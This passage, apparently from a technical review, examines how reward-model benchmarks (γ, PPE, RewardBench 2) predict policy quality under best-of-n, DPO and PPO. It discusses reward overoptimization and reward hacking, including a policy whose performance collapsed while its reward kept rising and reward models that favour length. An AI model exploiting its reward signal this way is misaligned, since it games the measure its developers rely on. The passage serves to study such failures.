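| 70% | 1.4 | 35% |
| 75% | 1.0 | 50% |
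| 80% | 0.73 | 65% |
| 90% | 0.32 | 90% |

The real share rises steeply in the middle of the table, nearly doubling as accuracy goes from 70% to 80%. The NDR is the square root of the real share, so it rises more slowly, from 0.59 to 0.81.

The measured best-of-n results only partly followed this curve. Some combinations were far from it, and combinations with equal accuracy could behave very differently. As n increased, the gold score hardly fell for any proxy when the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, but it fell noticeably for almost all proxies when the gold model was trained with 15% of labels flipped. Independent normal noise can't make the gold score fall, so Wen and colleagues conclude that other forms of Goodhart's law are involved and that measuring accuracy alone isn't enough to detect them.

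The second result may partly reflect errors in the gold model. One of the declining proxies was trained on unflipped labels, so it was probably more accurate than the gold model used to evaluate it. At high n, it may have selected good responses that the gold model scored too low, and the experiment would still count this as overoptimization. Rotating the gold role among ten models produces 90 combinations, but in many of them the gold model is a deliberately damaged reward model.

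### Errors that flipped labels do not produce

Random flips also produce a narrow kind of error. Suppose 90% of labellers would prefer response A to response B. If researchers flip 20% of the labels at random, 74% still favour A. Bradley-Terry training would put A about 2.2 points ahead before the flips and about 1.0 after. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same for every pair as long as fewer than half of the labels are flipped. With unlimited data, all ten reward models would rank all responses identically. They differ only because the data are limited, so each model learns some of its flipped labels as if they were real preferences.

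Such errors are scattered, whereas a reward model that has learned to overrate long answers or confident prose makes systematic errors, which optimization can exploit much more easily. All ten models share a base model and training pairs, so they probably also share most of their systematic errors, which the experiment therefore can't detect. Wen and colleagues also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses before training, which removes one common source of bias.

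The flips also made the proxies vary along a single scale from clean to noisy. Almost any reasonable measure would rank such proxies in roughly the right order, which could be why so many different measures did equally well. Choosing among public reward models is harder for developers because those models differ in base model, data and training method all at once.

### Lost gain along the whole best-of-n curve

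Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, used 14 public reward models. They worked mainly with mathematics, where they could check responses against known answers. Nine of the models score a whole response. The other five are process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and they combined the step scores with a geometric mean. The two policies were MetaMATH-Mistral-7B, which specializes in mathematics, and Llama 3 8B Instruct.

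Kim and colleagues argue that a benchmark should not aim directly at the result of one optimization method, since best-of-n and PPO can favour different reward models. They propose that it should predict a quantity they call the degree of overoptimization, γ. To measure it, they draw 1,024 responses to each of 500 problems, run best-of-n with the proxy, and score the selected responses with the gold reward. They fit the 2022 best-of-n formula to the scores, which gives a curve g(x), where x is the square root of the KL divergence. Selecting by the gold reward itself gives a second curve, f(x). Then

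γ = ∫|f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫f(x) dx

with both integrals running from 0 to the largest x in the experiment. If the area under the gold curve is 2.0 and the area under the proxy's curve is 1.2, and the proxy's curve never rises above the gold one, γ is 0.8/2.0 = 0.4. Lower values are better, whereas a high "degree of overoptimization" in the paper by Wen and colleagues is good.

As long as g stays below f, γ is 1 minus the ratio of the two areas, so it is close to 1 minus an NDR averaged over the whole curve. A proxy that selects at random has a γ of about 1. A proxy that improves the responses for a while and then makes them much worse also has a γ of about 1, if the areas above and below zero cancel and g stays below f. A proxy that always captures half of the possible gain has a γ of 0.5, even if its gold score never falls. Although γ is named for overoptimization, it measures how much of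 the possible gain the proxy fails to capture, whatever the cause.

Kim and colleagues measured γ twice, once against the correct answers and once against a gold reward model. As the gold model, they used Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-Qwen-2.5-7B, the process reward model that had done best in best-of-64 selection. With the MetaMATH policy, the gold model's own γ against the correct answers was 0.416, meaning that about 42% of the available gain was lost. Yet the other 13 reward models ranked almost the same under the gold model as under the correct answers, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the paper's two sets of γ values. A gold model can therefore be far from perfect and still rank proxies well, at least when the proxies differ in quality as much as these did and the gold model is good at the task.

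The Llama figures are probably not an independent second confirmation. For 12 of the 13 reward models, the γ against the gold model is 0.567 times the γ against the correct answers, to the last printed digit. Two separate measurements would be unlikely to produce such a constant ratio.

γ predicted the accuracy of best-of-64 selection very well, but on the same 500 problems this is close to circular, since the best-of-64 result is one point on the curve that γ summarizes. The researchers' other tests are more informative. The relationship also held on 390 problems from the Chinese college entrance exam, and for PPO, γ explained more than 70% of the variance in the trained policies' accuracy.

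However, the PPO result is based on small differences in accuracy. Best-of-64 with the MetaMATH policy got between 26.2% and 56.2% of the problems right, depending on the reward model. After PPO, the range was only 26.0% to 30.2%. With 500 problems, the standard error of each figure is about 2 percentage points. Kim and colleagues were also limited to ten reward models for PPO with one policy and nine with the other.

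### Sixteen ways to build a test set

Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scores per reward model, too many for a routine benchmark. Kim and colleagues therefore built 16 test sets from the same 500 problems and checked how well a reward model's result on each one predicted its γ. The test sets differ in where their correct and incorrect solutions come from, how many of each they include, and how they are scored. Under the strict rule, a reward model scores a point only if it ranks every correct solution above every incorrect one. Under the averaging rule, its score is the share of correct-incorrect pairs it orders correctly. For 11 of the 16 test sets, the table gives the r² between reward models' results and γ, with γ measured against the correct answers.

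| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Rule | MetaMATH | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | Pair | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Human | 1 from a random model | Pair | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 1 from GPT-4 without RLHF | Pair | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 1 from a random model | Pair | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 3 styles of one GPT-4o solution | Strict | 0.21 | 0.07 |
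| GPT-4o rewrite | 3 from random models | Strict | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 9 from random models | Strict | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | 9 from random models | Averaging | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 3 styles of one GPT-4o solution | 3 styles of one GPT-4o solution | Averaging | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| 3 from random models | 3 from random models | Strict | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 3 from random models | 3 from random models | Averaging | 0.89 | 0.71 |

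The first row is the mathematics part of RewardBench, where accuracy does not predict how well the optimized policy performs. Its human solutions average 219 tokens and skip steps, while the machine-written ones average 407, so a reward model can order a pair correctly or incorrectly because of style. One small reward model from the OpenAssistant project ordered 95.1% of these pairs correctly, but only 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions in its own style. The same model came last of the 14 in best-of-64 selection. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B came second, though it ordered only 66.4% of the original pairs correctly.

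Based on their results, Kim and colleagues recommend that correct and incorrect responses differ as little as possible except in correctness. They also recommend including several of both for each prompt, with many comparisons between them. Finally, they recommend taking responses from many different language models, because restyling one solution adds little variety. By a measure based on text embeddings, incorrect solutions from randomly chosen models were almost five times as diverse as three restyled versions of one.

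The table shows roughly how much each recommendation contributes. With GPT-4o rewrites as the correct solutions, taking the incorrect one from a random model instead of from GPT-4 without RLHF raised r² from 0.18 to 0.82 for the MetaMATH policy. Adding eight more incorrect solutions raised it only to 0.94. The extra solutions mattered more for the Llama policy, raising r² from 0.60 to 0.80. Someone with a small budget should therefore improve the source of the responses before adding more of them.

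Kim and colleagues also tried their recipe on coding and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 selection. In coding, it predicted the best-of-16 results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench, another public benchmark. In safety, its Spearman correlation with the results was above 0.6, while RM-Bench had a strong negative correlation, so reward models that did well on RM-Bench tended to select worse responses. With nine models, though, two unrelated rankings have a correlation of at least 0.6, positive or negative, about 10% of the time. The responses in this test were also judged by GPT-4o-mini.

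### When a benchmark fits γ too closely

Test sets that predicted γ better also predicted the PPO results better up to a point, after which the relationship reversed. One test set with an r² of about 0.9 for γ had an r² of only 0.74 for PPO accuracy, while another reached more than 0.83. Kim and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law and advise benchmark builders to monitor γ without making it the target.

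They trace the reversal to the scoring rule. The strict rule suits best-of-n, where one overrated response can be chosen over better ones. PPO learns from all the responses it samples, so a reward model that usually orders pairs correctly can give it a useful signal even if it fails the strict rule on most prompts. The averaging rule gives credit for those correctly ordered pairs. Since γ comes from best-of-n, a test set tuned to γ would also be tuned to best-of-n.

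This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the reversal is weak. With ten reward models, a 95% confidence interval around an r² of 0.74 is about 0.25 to 0.93, so chance could easily explain the gap between 0.74 and 0.83.

### Public reward models and reinforcement learning

In a newer experiment on general chat prompts, agreement with the gold model predicted the optimized policy's performance far less well. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 public reward models. They used RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs less compute than PPO, and repeated each run three times. The gold model was ArmoRM, another public reward model, which they used both to rank the test responses and to compute the final scores.

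The Spearman correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the gain in gold score was below 0.4 for all four language models and negative in some settings. With 13 reward models, an individual correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be statistically significant. Results were similar with a different gold model or a GPT judge in place of ArmoRM, and with a second set of prompts.

Shang and colleagues argue that accuracy is a poor predictor because it counts all mistakes equally. In reinforcement learning, a response generally becomes more likely only if its reward is above the policy's current average. Suppose the average proxy score is 2.0, and the proxy gives the better response 1.2 and the worse one 1.5. The order is wrong, but training will make both less likely. If the scores were 2.5 and 2.8, training would favour the worse response. The researchers' harm-aware accuracy therefore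 does not count an error when all the worse responses score below the average. It usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy, but it too stayed below 0.4. Giving less weight to responses that the policy rarely produces did not help consistently.

Wen and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.61 with PPO. The two tests used different algorithms, prompts and reward models. Wen and colleagues used ten versions of one reward model, trained on labels with different amounts of noise. The 13 public models were trained on preference labels from different people and models, so they can disagree with ArmoRM without being worse.

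Accuracy predicts policy quality even less reliably when the reward models have similar accuracies. *R-Align* (2026) tested reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Their accuracies on HelpSteer3, a preference dataset, all fell between 73% and 76%, and the Pearson correlation with the quality of the trained policies was 0.366. A second score, which also measures whether the reasoning is sound, had a correlation of 0.947. Leading reward models often have accuracies this close, so a developer choosing among them would learn little from another accuracy test.

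*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares its rankings with best-of-N and PPO results, and reports a higher correlation with them than other benchmarks have. Most of these studies score the optimized policy with another model or an answer key, but Frick and colleagues trained policies and asked people to vote on them.

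## Checking offline measures against 12,190 human votes

Frick and colleagues used human votes in place of the gold model from earlier experiments. They trained nine policies, each with a different public reward model, and had visitors to Chatbot Arena vote on the results. They then looked for offline measures that would have predicted the votes. Such measures need only existing responses and no policy training. The resulting benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), was published at ICLR 2025. Researchers still use PPE. For example, *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports scores on both of its halves.

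### Nine policies and six days of voting

The nine reward models had between 7 billion and 340 billion parameters and mostly came from the top of RewardBench. The starting policy was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 7,000 came from visitors to Chatbot Arena, and the rest were exam questions and math problems.

Each reward model scored the same 128,000 responses. Its highest-scoring response to a prompt became the preferred one. For the rejected one, the researchers drew a rank at random and used the same rank for all nine reward models. If they drew rank 9, the rejected response was the one each reward model had ranked ninth. They then used DPO to train one policy on each reward model's set of 8,000 pairs, with identical settings.

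The preferred response is therefore always a best-of-16 selection. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, that kind of answer enters the training data as the example to follow.

From 10 to 16 September 2024, visitors cast 12,190 votes in blind comparisons among the nine policies, the unmodified starting model and two other Llama models, with about 2,000 votes per model. The researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to get an Arena score for each policy, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

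The scores ranged from 1216 for the policy trained with Athene-RM-70B down to 1172 for the one trained with Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. A 44-point gap means the top policy should beat the bottom one in about 56% of votes. Four of the nine policies scored below the unmodified model they started from, which scored 1178 (95% interval 1168 to 1187). Their 95% intervals all overlap with that range, so the votes don't show that training with these four reward models did harm, only that it brought no measurable benefit. Another four policies had intervals entirely above the unmodified model's, and the ninth, trained with ArmoRM, fell between these two groups.

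Larger reward models did not always produce better policies. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model led to a policy score of 1204, compared with 1173 for the 20-billion-parameter version, and the largest of the nine reward models led to the lowest score.

### Human pairs and best-of-K curves

One half of PPE consists of 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, with responses from 20 language models. Accuracy on these pairs, which excludes ties, can't be expected to approach 100%, because each pair has only one visitor's vote. Athene-RM-70B reached 66.6%. *R-Align* reports similar scores for much newer models: 69.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 64.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. The highest achievable accuracy is probably not far above 70%.

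The other half uses five benchmarks with checkable answers: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH, GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (following precise instructions). Each prompt has 32 responses, all from one of four language models. The researchers generally dropped prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, since those give a reward model little to choose between.

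They then drew a best-of-K curve for each reward model, K being their name for N. For every K from 1 to 32, the curve gives the share of selected responses that are correct, averaged over random subsets of K responses. Three numbers summarize it:

- The maximum score is the highest point anywhere on the curve.
- The end score is the value at K = 32.
- The error against the best available answer is the squared difference between the correctness of the selected response and that of the best response in the subset, averaged over subsets and over all values of K.

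Correctness is 0 or 1, so the squared difference is 1 when the reward model picks a wrong answer although a right one was available, and 0 otherwise. The error is therefore the average vertical gap between the reward model's curve and a perfect selector's. Kim and colleagues' γ measures much the same gap, but uses a different horizontal axis and expresses the gap as a share of the possible gain.

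Suppose 16 of the 32 responses to a prompt are correct. A reward model ranks one wrong response first, then the 16 correct ones, then the other 15 wrong ones.

| K | Reward model's selection is correct | Perfect selector is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 73% | 76% |
| 4 | 84% | 95% |
| 8 | 75% | 99.9% |
| 16 | 50% | 100% |
| 32 | 0% | 100% |

The maximum score is 0.84, the end score is 0 and the error is 0.51, yet this reward model ranks the correct response above the wrong one in 94% of pairs. A developer who knew in advance to stop at K = 4 would be quite happy with it, so the maximum score is a poor measure of overoptimization.

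### Falling curves on programming problems

On MBPP-Plus, many of the reward models' curves fall as K grows. The pool of responses and the unit tests are the same at every K, and the chance that the subset contains a working program rises with K. A falling curve therefore means that the reward model picks worse programs when it has more to choose from.

The first step of the curve follows from pairwise accuracy. If a share p of the responses is correct, and the reward model orders a share a of correct-wrong pairs correctly, then its selection from two independent samples is correct with probability

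p² + 2p(1 − p)a

Choosing the higher-scored of two samples changes the success rate by 2p(1 − p)(a − 1/2), where p is the share of programs that work and a is how often the reward model scores a working program above a failing one. If a is below one half, the success rate falls as soon as a second sample is added. On MBPP-Plus, InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model ordered 44% of pairs correctly, NaiveVerbosityModel, a baseline that favours longer responses, ordered 31% correctly, and OffsetBias ordered 74% correctly. On a prompt where half of the programs work, choosing between two samples would lower the success rate to 47% with InternLM2 and to about 40% with NaiveVerbosityModel, but raise it to 62% with OffsetBias.

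A curve that falls from the start comes from a reward model that is wrong about code in general, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. A curve that rises before it falls, as in the worked example, is harder to catch, but comparing its maximum score with its end score helps. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the InternLM2 model had a maximum of 0.565 and an end score of 0.462 on responses from Claude 3 Haiku. On responses from Llama 3 8B, its maximum was 0.608 and its end score was 0.581. The maximum is the best of 32 noisy points, so a gap of two or three percentage points may be chance, but a gap of ten is hard to attribute to chance. The same reward model can evidently be fairly safe with one policy and not with another.

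The curves also stop early, at K = 32, which corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 2.5 nats by the best-of-n formula. Frick and colleagues consider this very similar to the divergence reached in training with methods such as PPO, but it is only about a quarter of the 10 nats typical of OpenAI's summarization policies. A reward model whose curve is flat at K = 32 could pass this test and still fail under longer optimization.

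### What predicted the votes

Accuracy on the human pairs best predicted the Arena scores. Frick and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 77% for their evaluations. Here are the nine reward models with three of the measures. The end scores are averages over the four language models that supplied responses.

| Reward model | Arena score of trained policy | Accuracy on human pairs | ρ over 20 language models | End score |
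|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 0.91 | 0.56 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 62.1% | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| ArmoRM-8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 0.88 | 0.56 |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 61.0% | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | 59.3% | 0.86 | 0.58 |

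Across these nine rows, the correlation with the Arena score is 0.71 for accuracy, 0.45 for the end score and −0.05 for rho. The correlation for accuracy is 0.79 when accuracy is measured only on coding prompts and 0.57 when it is measured only on mathematics prompts, so the reported 77% is towards the top of a range.

The correctness tests were less predictive, although their average over the five benchmarks had some predictive power. It predicted votes best when the score averaged was pairwise accuracy or the area under the ROC curve, which is roughly the probability that a correct response scores above a wrong one. MATH was the most predictive single benchmark. Human votes can differ from correctness, as they did for InternLM2-7B. It scores broken programs above working ones, but its policy still came third in the votes, presumably because few visitors ran any code.

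Frick and colleagues also suspect that the best-of-K scores matter less for DPO than for other methods. DPO trains on responses sampled beforehand, so the policy doesn't generate new responses during training that the reward model might overrate.

The correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.80 when the researchers gave most weight to each reward model's weakest category. They measured accuracy on six kinds of prompt, such as hard, easy and coding prompts, and rescaled the scores for each kind to have the same mean and spread across reward models. Then they replaced the average over categories with a value at or near the minimum. The idea is that a policy in training can exploit any area where the reward model is weak, so strength elsewhere doesn't make up for it. That is plausible, but such a small increase with nine reward models is no evidence for it. The same change helped for nearly every measure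 they tried, which is somewhat better evidence, though all the measures use the same nine policies.

Scores on RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes. But the researchers had picked the nine reward models partly because they did well on RewardBench, and selecting models this way weakens any correlation. RewardBench may still separate good reward models from bad ones.

### Why rank correlation came out near zero

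Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau had almost no correlation with the votes. In PPE, both coefficients compare rankings of the 20 language models, not rankings of responses to a prompt. The result therefore doesn't show that rank correlation over responses is a poor way to evaluate reward models. To get the reward model's ranking, PPE had it judge all the pairs and counted how often each language model won. It then compared this ranking with the one from the human votes.

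Of the nine reward models, Skywork-Gemma-27B has the highest rank correlation (rho = 0.95) but the lowest accuracy (56.6%). Its rho can be high despite its low accuracy because each language model appears in about 1,600 pairs, and the reward model's errors mostly cancel over that many. They don't cancel in the same way in training, where every wrong choice among 16 responses goes into the data.

OffsetBias shows the opposite pattern, with a rho of only 0.69 but a policy that ranked fourth. Any preference it may have for the style of certain language models could do little harm here, because all 16 responses to a prompt came from the same Llama model.

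Accuracy on pairs is within-prompt tau on another scale, so Athene-RM-70B's 66.6% equals an average tau of 0.33. The best predictor in PPE and one of the worst are therefore the same statistic, computed over responses in the first case and over language models in the second. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, Frick, Li and colleagues' own summary of the work, suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training and Spearman's rho to choose a judge for comparing language models. PPE's data can't show whether a rho over five or sixteen responses per prompt would predict better than accuracy, because people voted on only two responses at a time.

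### How much nine reward models can settle

Accuracy's correlation of 0.77 with the votes, measured across nine reward models, has a 95% interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95, so accuracy could explain anywhere from about 5% to 90% of the variation in the votes. Model-level rho's correlation of −0.05 is compatible with anything from about −0.69 to 0.63, so it could still turn out to be a useful predictor. Accuracy was also the best result in a main comparison that covers at least 74 combinations of measure and prompt category or benchmark, and the best of so many will usually look better than it is.

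The nine Arena scores have a standard deviation of 17 points, and each has a standard error of about 5, so most of the spread reflects real differences between the policies, and more votes would hardly have helped. Some of those differences may not come from the reward models, though. The researchers trained only one policy with each reward model, and how much the scores would change if they repeated the training is unknown.

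Much of the correlation depends on the two Athene models, which come first and second on both accuracy and votes. Without them, the correlation across the table drops from 0.71 to 0.28. Zhilin Wang (2025), in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, points out that the group behind PPE also built Athene, and that it is unclear whether Athene's training data came from the same distribution as the test. If it did, Athene would have an advantage both in predicting Arena votes and in training a policy that Arena visitors like. Wang is not neutral either, having led the work on the dataset behind Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which came last. But even if Athene had no unfair advantage, the accuracy test, most of the training prompts and the final votes all come from Chatbot Arena, which is about the most favourable setting for accuracy to predict votes. The relationship would probably be weaker for a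 developer whose users are lawyers or schoolchildren.

Frick and colleagues acknowledge that using DPO also limits the result. PPO allows more overoptimization, and Malik and colleagues later found that PPO results were harder to predict from benchmarks than best-of-N results.

*R-Align* compared two reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had almost identical accuracies on PPE's human pairs, 65.2% and 65.1%. It used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning. The policy kept improving under Qwen3-14B, but under RRM-32B its average performance collapsed even as its reward kept rising. Two reward models are too few to estimate a correlation, but the result shows that nearly equal accuracy doesn't guarantee similar policies.

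### Length and formatting in the votes

Human votes also have biases. NaiveVerbosityModel agreed with voters on 59.8% of pairs, more than three of the nine reward models did, including Nemotron-4-340B. This suggests that voters tend to prefer the longer response.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjust for this in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* by adding style features to the Bradley-Terry model, so that part of a win can be attributed to length or formatting instead of to the language model. The length feature is the difference between the two responses' lengths divided by their sum. A 20-token difference therefore gives 0.02 for responses of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 for responses of 40 and 20. Length mattered far more than headers, bold text or lists.

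With this adjustment, the gap between the best and worst of the nine policies shrinks only from 44 points to 39. The order barely changes, and the same four policies remain below the unmodified model. The correlations with accuracy on human pairs fall slightly, while those with the correctness tests do not change. So style doesn't explain most of the differences between these policies. Li and colleagues note that their analysis is observational, so the adjustment could err in either direction. Working through a problem step by step makes an answer both longer and better, and the adjustment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

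PPE's human pairs also test reward models that served as gold in other experiments. ArmoRM, the gold model of Shang and colleagues, agreed with Arena voters on 60.6% of pairs, and Eurus-RM-7B, the gold model of Ichihara and colleagues, on 62.0%. Both rates are only slightly above that of the baseline that favours length. Even if 70% is the highest agreement possible, a policy that gains on either of these gold scores may gain little with users. ArmoRM's policy in this experiment scored 11 points more than the unmodified model, equivalent to winning fewer than 52 of every 100 votes against it.

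## RewardBench 2 and the gap between selecting answers and training

Frick and colleagues trained their policies with DPO. Malik and colleagues compared scores on their benchmark, RewardBench 2 (ICLR 2026), with results from the two other main uses of a reward model, best-of-N selection and PPO. The benchmark predicted the selection results well, but some of the reward models with the highest scores gave poor results in PPO.

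### One right answer among four

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains:

- Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether a reward model notices factual errors.
- Precise Instruction Following (160) uses requests such as "Answer without the letter u".
- Math (183) covers questions from middle school to college level.
- Safety (450) tests whether a reward model prefers the right response to potentially harmful requests.
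- Focus (495) pairs a good answer with answers to slightly different questions.
- Ties (102) uses questions with several equally good answers.

In every domain except Ties, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. A reward model gets the point only if it scores the correct response highest, so random guessing scores 25%. This is stricter than pairwise accuracy. A reward model that ranks the correct response higher in 88% of the correct-incorrect pairs could get anywhere from 64% to 88% of the prompts right, depending on whether its errors fall on different prompts or the same ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the domain scores, so a prompt in Precise Instruction Following counts about three times as much as one in Focus.

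One Ties prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. Part of the Ties score depends on whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives the seven colours scores between 3.0 and 4.0, and its highest score for a wrong answer is 2.5. The order is perfect, but the gap is 0.5 and the spread is 1.0, so the reward model loses the second part of the score. In training, such a reward model would give the policy a larger increase in reward for switching from the lowest-scoring colour to the highest than for switching from that wrong answer to the lowest-scoring colour.

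About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Malik and colleagues also checked that no prompt overlapped with twenty widely used tests of language models. Shared prompts would inflate the correlation between the benchmark and the tests it is supposed to predict.

### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

For the selection test, the policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven tasks: GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval+ (programming), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), PopQA (factual questions), IFEval (following instructions) and AlpacaEval 2 (general chat). For each of the 113 reward models, the researchers took the response it scored highest for each prompt and graded these responses as if they were the policy's answers.

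The Pearson correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and its average result on the seven tasks was 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive domain. Math was especially good at predicting results on programming and both mathematics tasks. Focus and Ties were less predictive, which Malik and colleagues attribute to the lack of a task that tests those skills. IFEval and PopQA were the hardest tasks to predict, but their results also correlated less with those on the other tasks.

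Because some domains are more useful than others, comparing average scores can mislead a developer. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Tulu 3 8B SFT on two preference datasets, the Tulu mix (270,000 pairs) and the Skywork mix (80,000 pairs). The best reward model trained on Skywork data averaged 66.7, compared with 63.5 for the best one trained on Tulu data. Its Focus score was much higher (93.7 against 71.3), but its Factuality score was lower (62.9 against 74.3). In best-of-16 selection, the same Skywork model averaged 50.0 on the seven tasks. Six reward models trained only on Tulu data had lower benchmark scores (49.8 to 60.0), but they averaged between 48.0 and 53.6 on those tasks, and five of them beat the Skywork model. A developer who cares about factual answers should compare Factuality scores before the average.

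The choice of policy also helped the correlation. Malik and colleagues tried stronger policies, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but too many of the 16 responses were correct. The reward model's choice of response therefore mattered less, and its result on one task did little to predict its result on another. The correlation of 0.87 thus applies to selection from a policy that often gets these tasks wrong. With a policy that usually gets them right, the benchmark would probably be less predictive, and choosing well would also improve results less.

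The spread of the reward models matters too. Malik and colleagues published individual scores for 17 of their own reward models, including three that they had deliberately made weak by training on flipped labels. Across all 17, the correlation between benchmark score and best-of-16 result is 0.91. Without the weak three it is 0.65. The drop is about what a standard formula for a wider range of scores predicts. If a correlation is r in one group, and a second group has u times the spread but the same scatter around the trend, the correlation in the second group is

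ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

The three weak models make the standard deviation of the benchmark scores 2.7 times as large. With r = 0.65, the formula gives a correlation of 0.92. The benchmark predicts each reward model's result about as precisely in either group, but the correlation is much higher when some of the models are very weak. The same applies to *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, which chose its 20 reward models for their varied performance on its benchmark. A developer usually chooses among a few good candidates, and should therefore expect a weaker correlation than either benchmark would show over its full range.

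### PPO with 17 reward models

Malik and colleagues then trained the same Tulu policy with PPO against each of the 17 reward models, using prompts from the Tulu mix and a KL penalty weight of 0.05. They scored each trained policy on nine tasks. The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO, and a version the same institute had trained with DPO on the Tulu mix averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
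|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from Tulu, training data includes the Tulu mix | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Built from Tulu, flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from Tulu, Skywork mix only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark did identify reward models that were too poor to use, but above that level its scores were little use for predicting how well the trained policies would do. The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but their policies finished within 1.2 points of each other. The reward model with a benchmark score of 49.8 gave the worst best-of-16 result of the nine, yet its policy reached 60.2. Two of the nine had the same base model, data and listed training settings, and their policies finished 0.8 points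 apart, so most of the differences within this group could be chance.

The way the results were measured may also have made the differences between reward models look smaller. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each training run, so a policy that improved and then got worse could still score well. A developer who trains for a fixed time without testing along the way could end up with the worse policy. The reported outcome is also an average over nine skills tests, and chat quality may depend more on the reward model. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes training one 7-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The largest reward model produced the best results on ArenaHard, a set of difficult chat prompts, even after an adjustment for style. The 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to reward longer outputs. Higher scores on the original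 RewardBench did not always lead to better ArenaHard results, and vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more.

Surprisingly, the three reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores of the 17 and the best results in best-of-16, but their policies finished at most 2.3 points above the untrained one. Without the three deliberately weak reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is −0.72. Other benchmarks also correlate negatively with the PPO results for the same 14 reward models: −0.81 for the original RewardBench, −0.72 for RM-Bench, −0.72 for the correctness half of PPE and −0.29 for PPE's human votes. Even the best-of-16 results correlate at −0.54 with the PPO results.

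These negative numbers depend on the mix of reward models, five of which were mismatched with the policy or its training prompts, so they don't show that improving a reward model's accuracy makes training worse. But a developer who ranked this group by any of the five benchmarks, or by a real selection test, would have put the worst choices for PPO at the top.

### What a change of lineage does

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for PPO should come from the same lineage as the policy. In their results, the effect appears even when the reward models share the same training data. Among reward models trained on the Tulu mix alone, with the same learning rate and for one epoch (one pass through the data), two built from Tulu led to PPO results of 59.5 and 60.3, while one built from Llama Instruct led to 56.4. Among reward models trained on both preference mixes, the one built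 from Tulu led to 60.4, while two built from Llama Instruct led to 54.5 and 55.8. In all these comparisons, the reward models built from Llama Instruct were better at best-of-16 selection. The gap in PPO results remained with a weaker KL penalty.

The two lineages are closely related, since Tulu 3 8B SFT and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues limited the PPO test to reward models that use the same tokenizer as the policy, because mixing tokenizers is complicated to implement. Their experiment therefore doesn't show whether a reward model from an unrelated family would do even worse.

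A reward model can have a fault that doesn't show up in best-of-16 selection but does in PPO training. This is because best-of-16 keeps the KL divergence from the initial policy to at most 1.8 nats, while PPO can move the policy much further.

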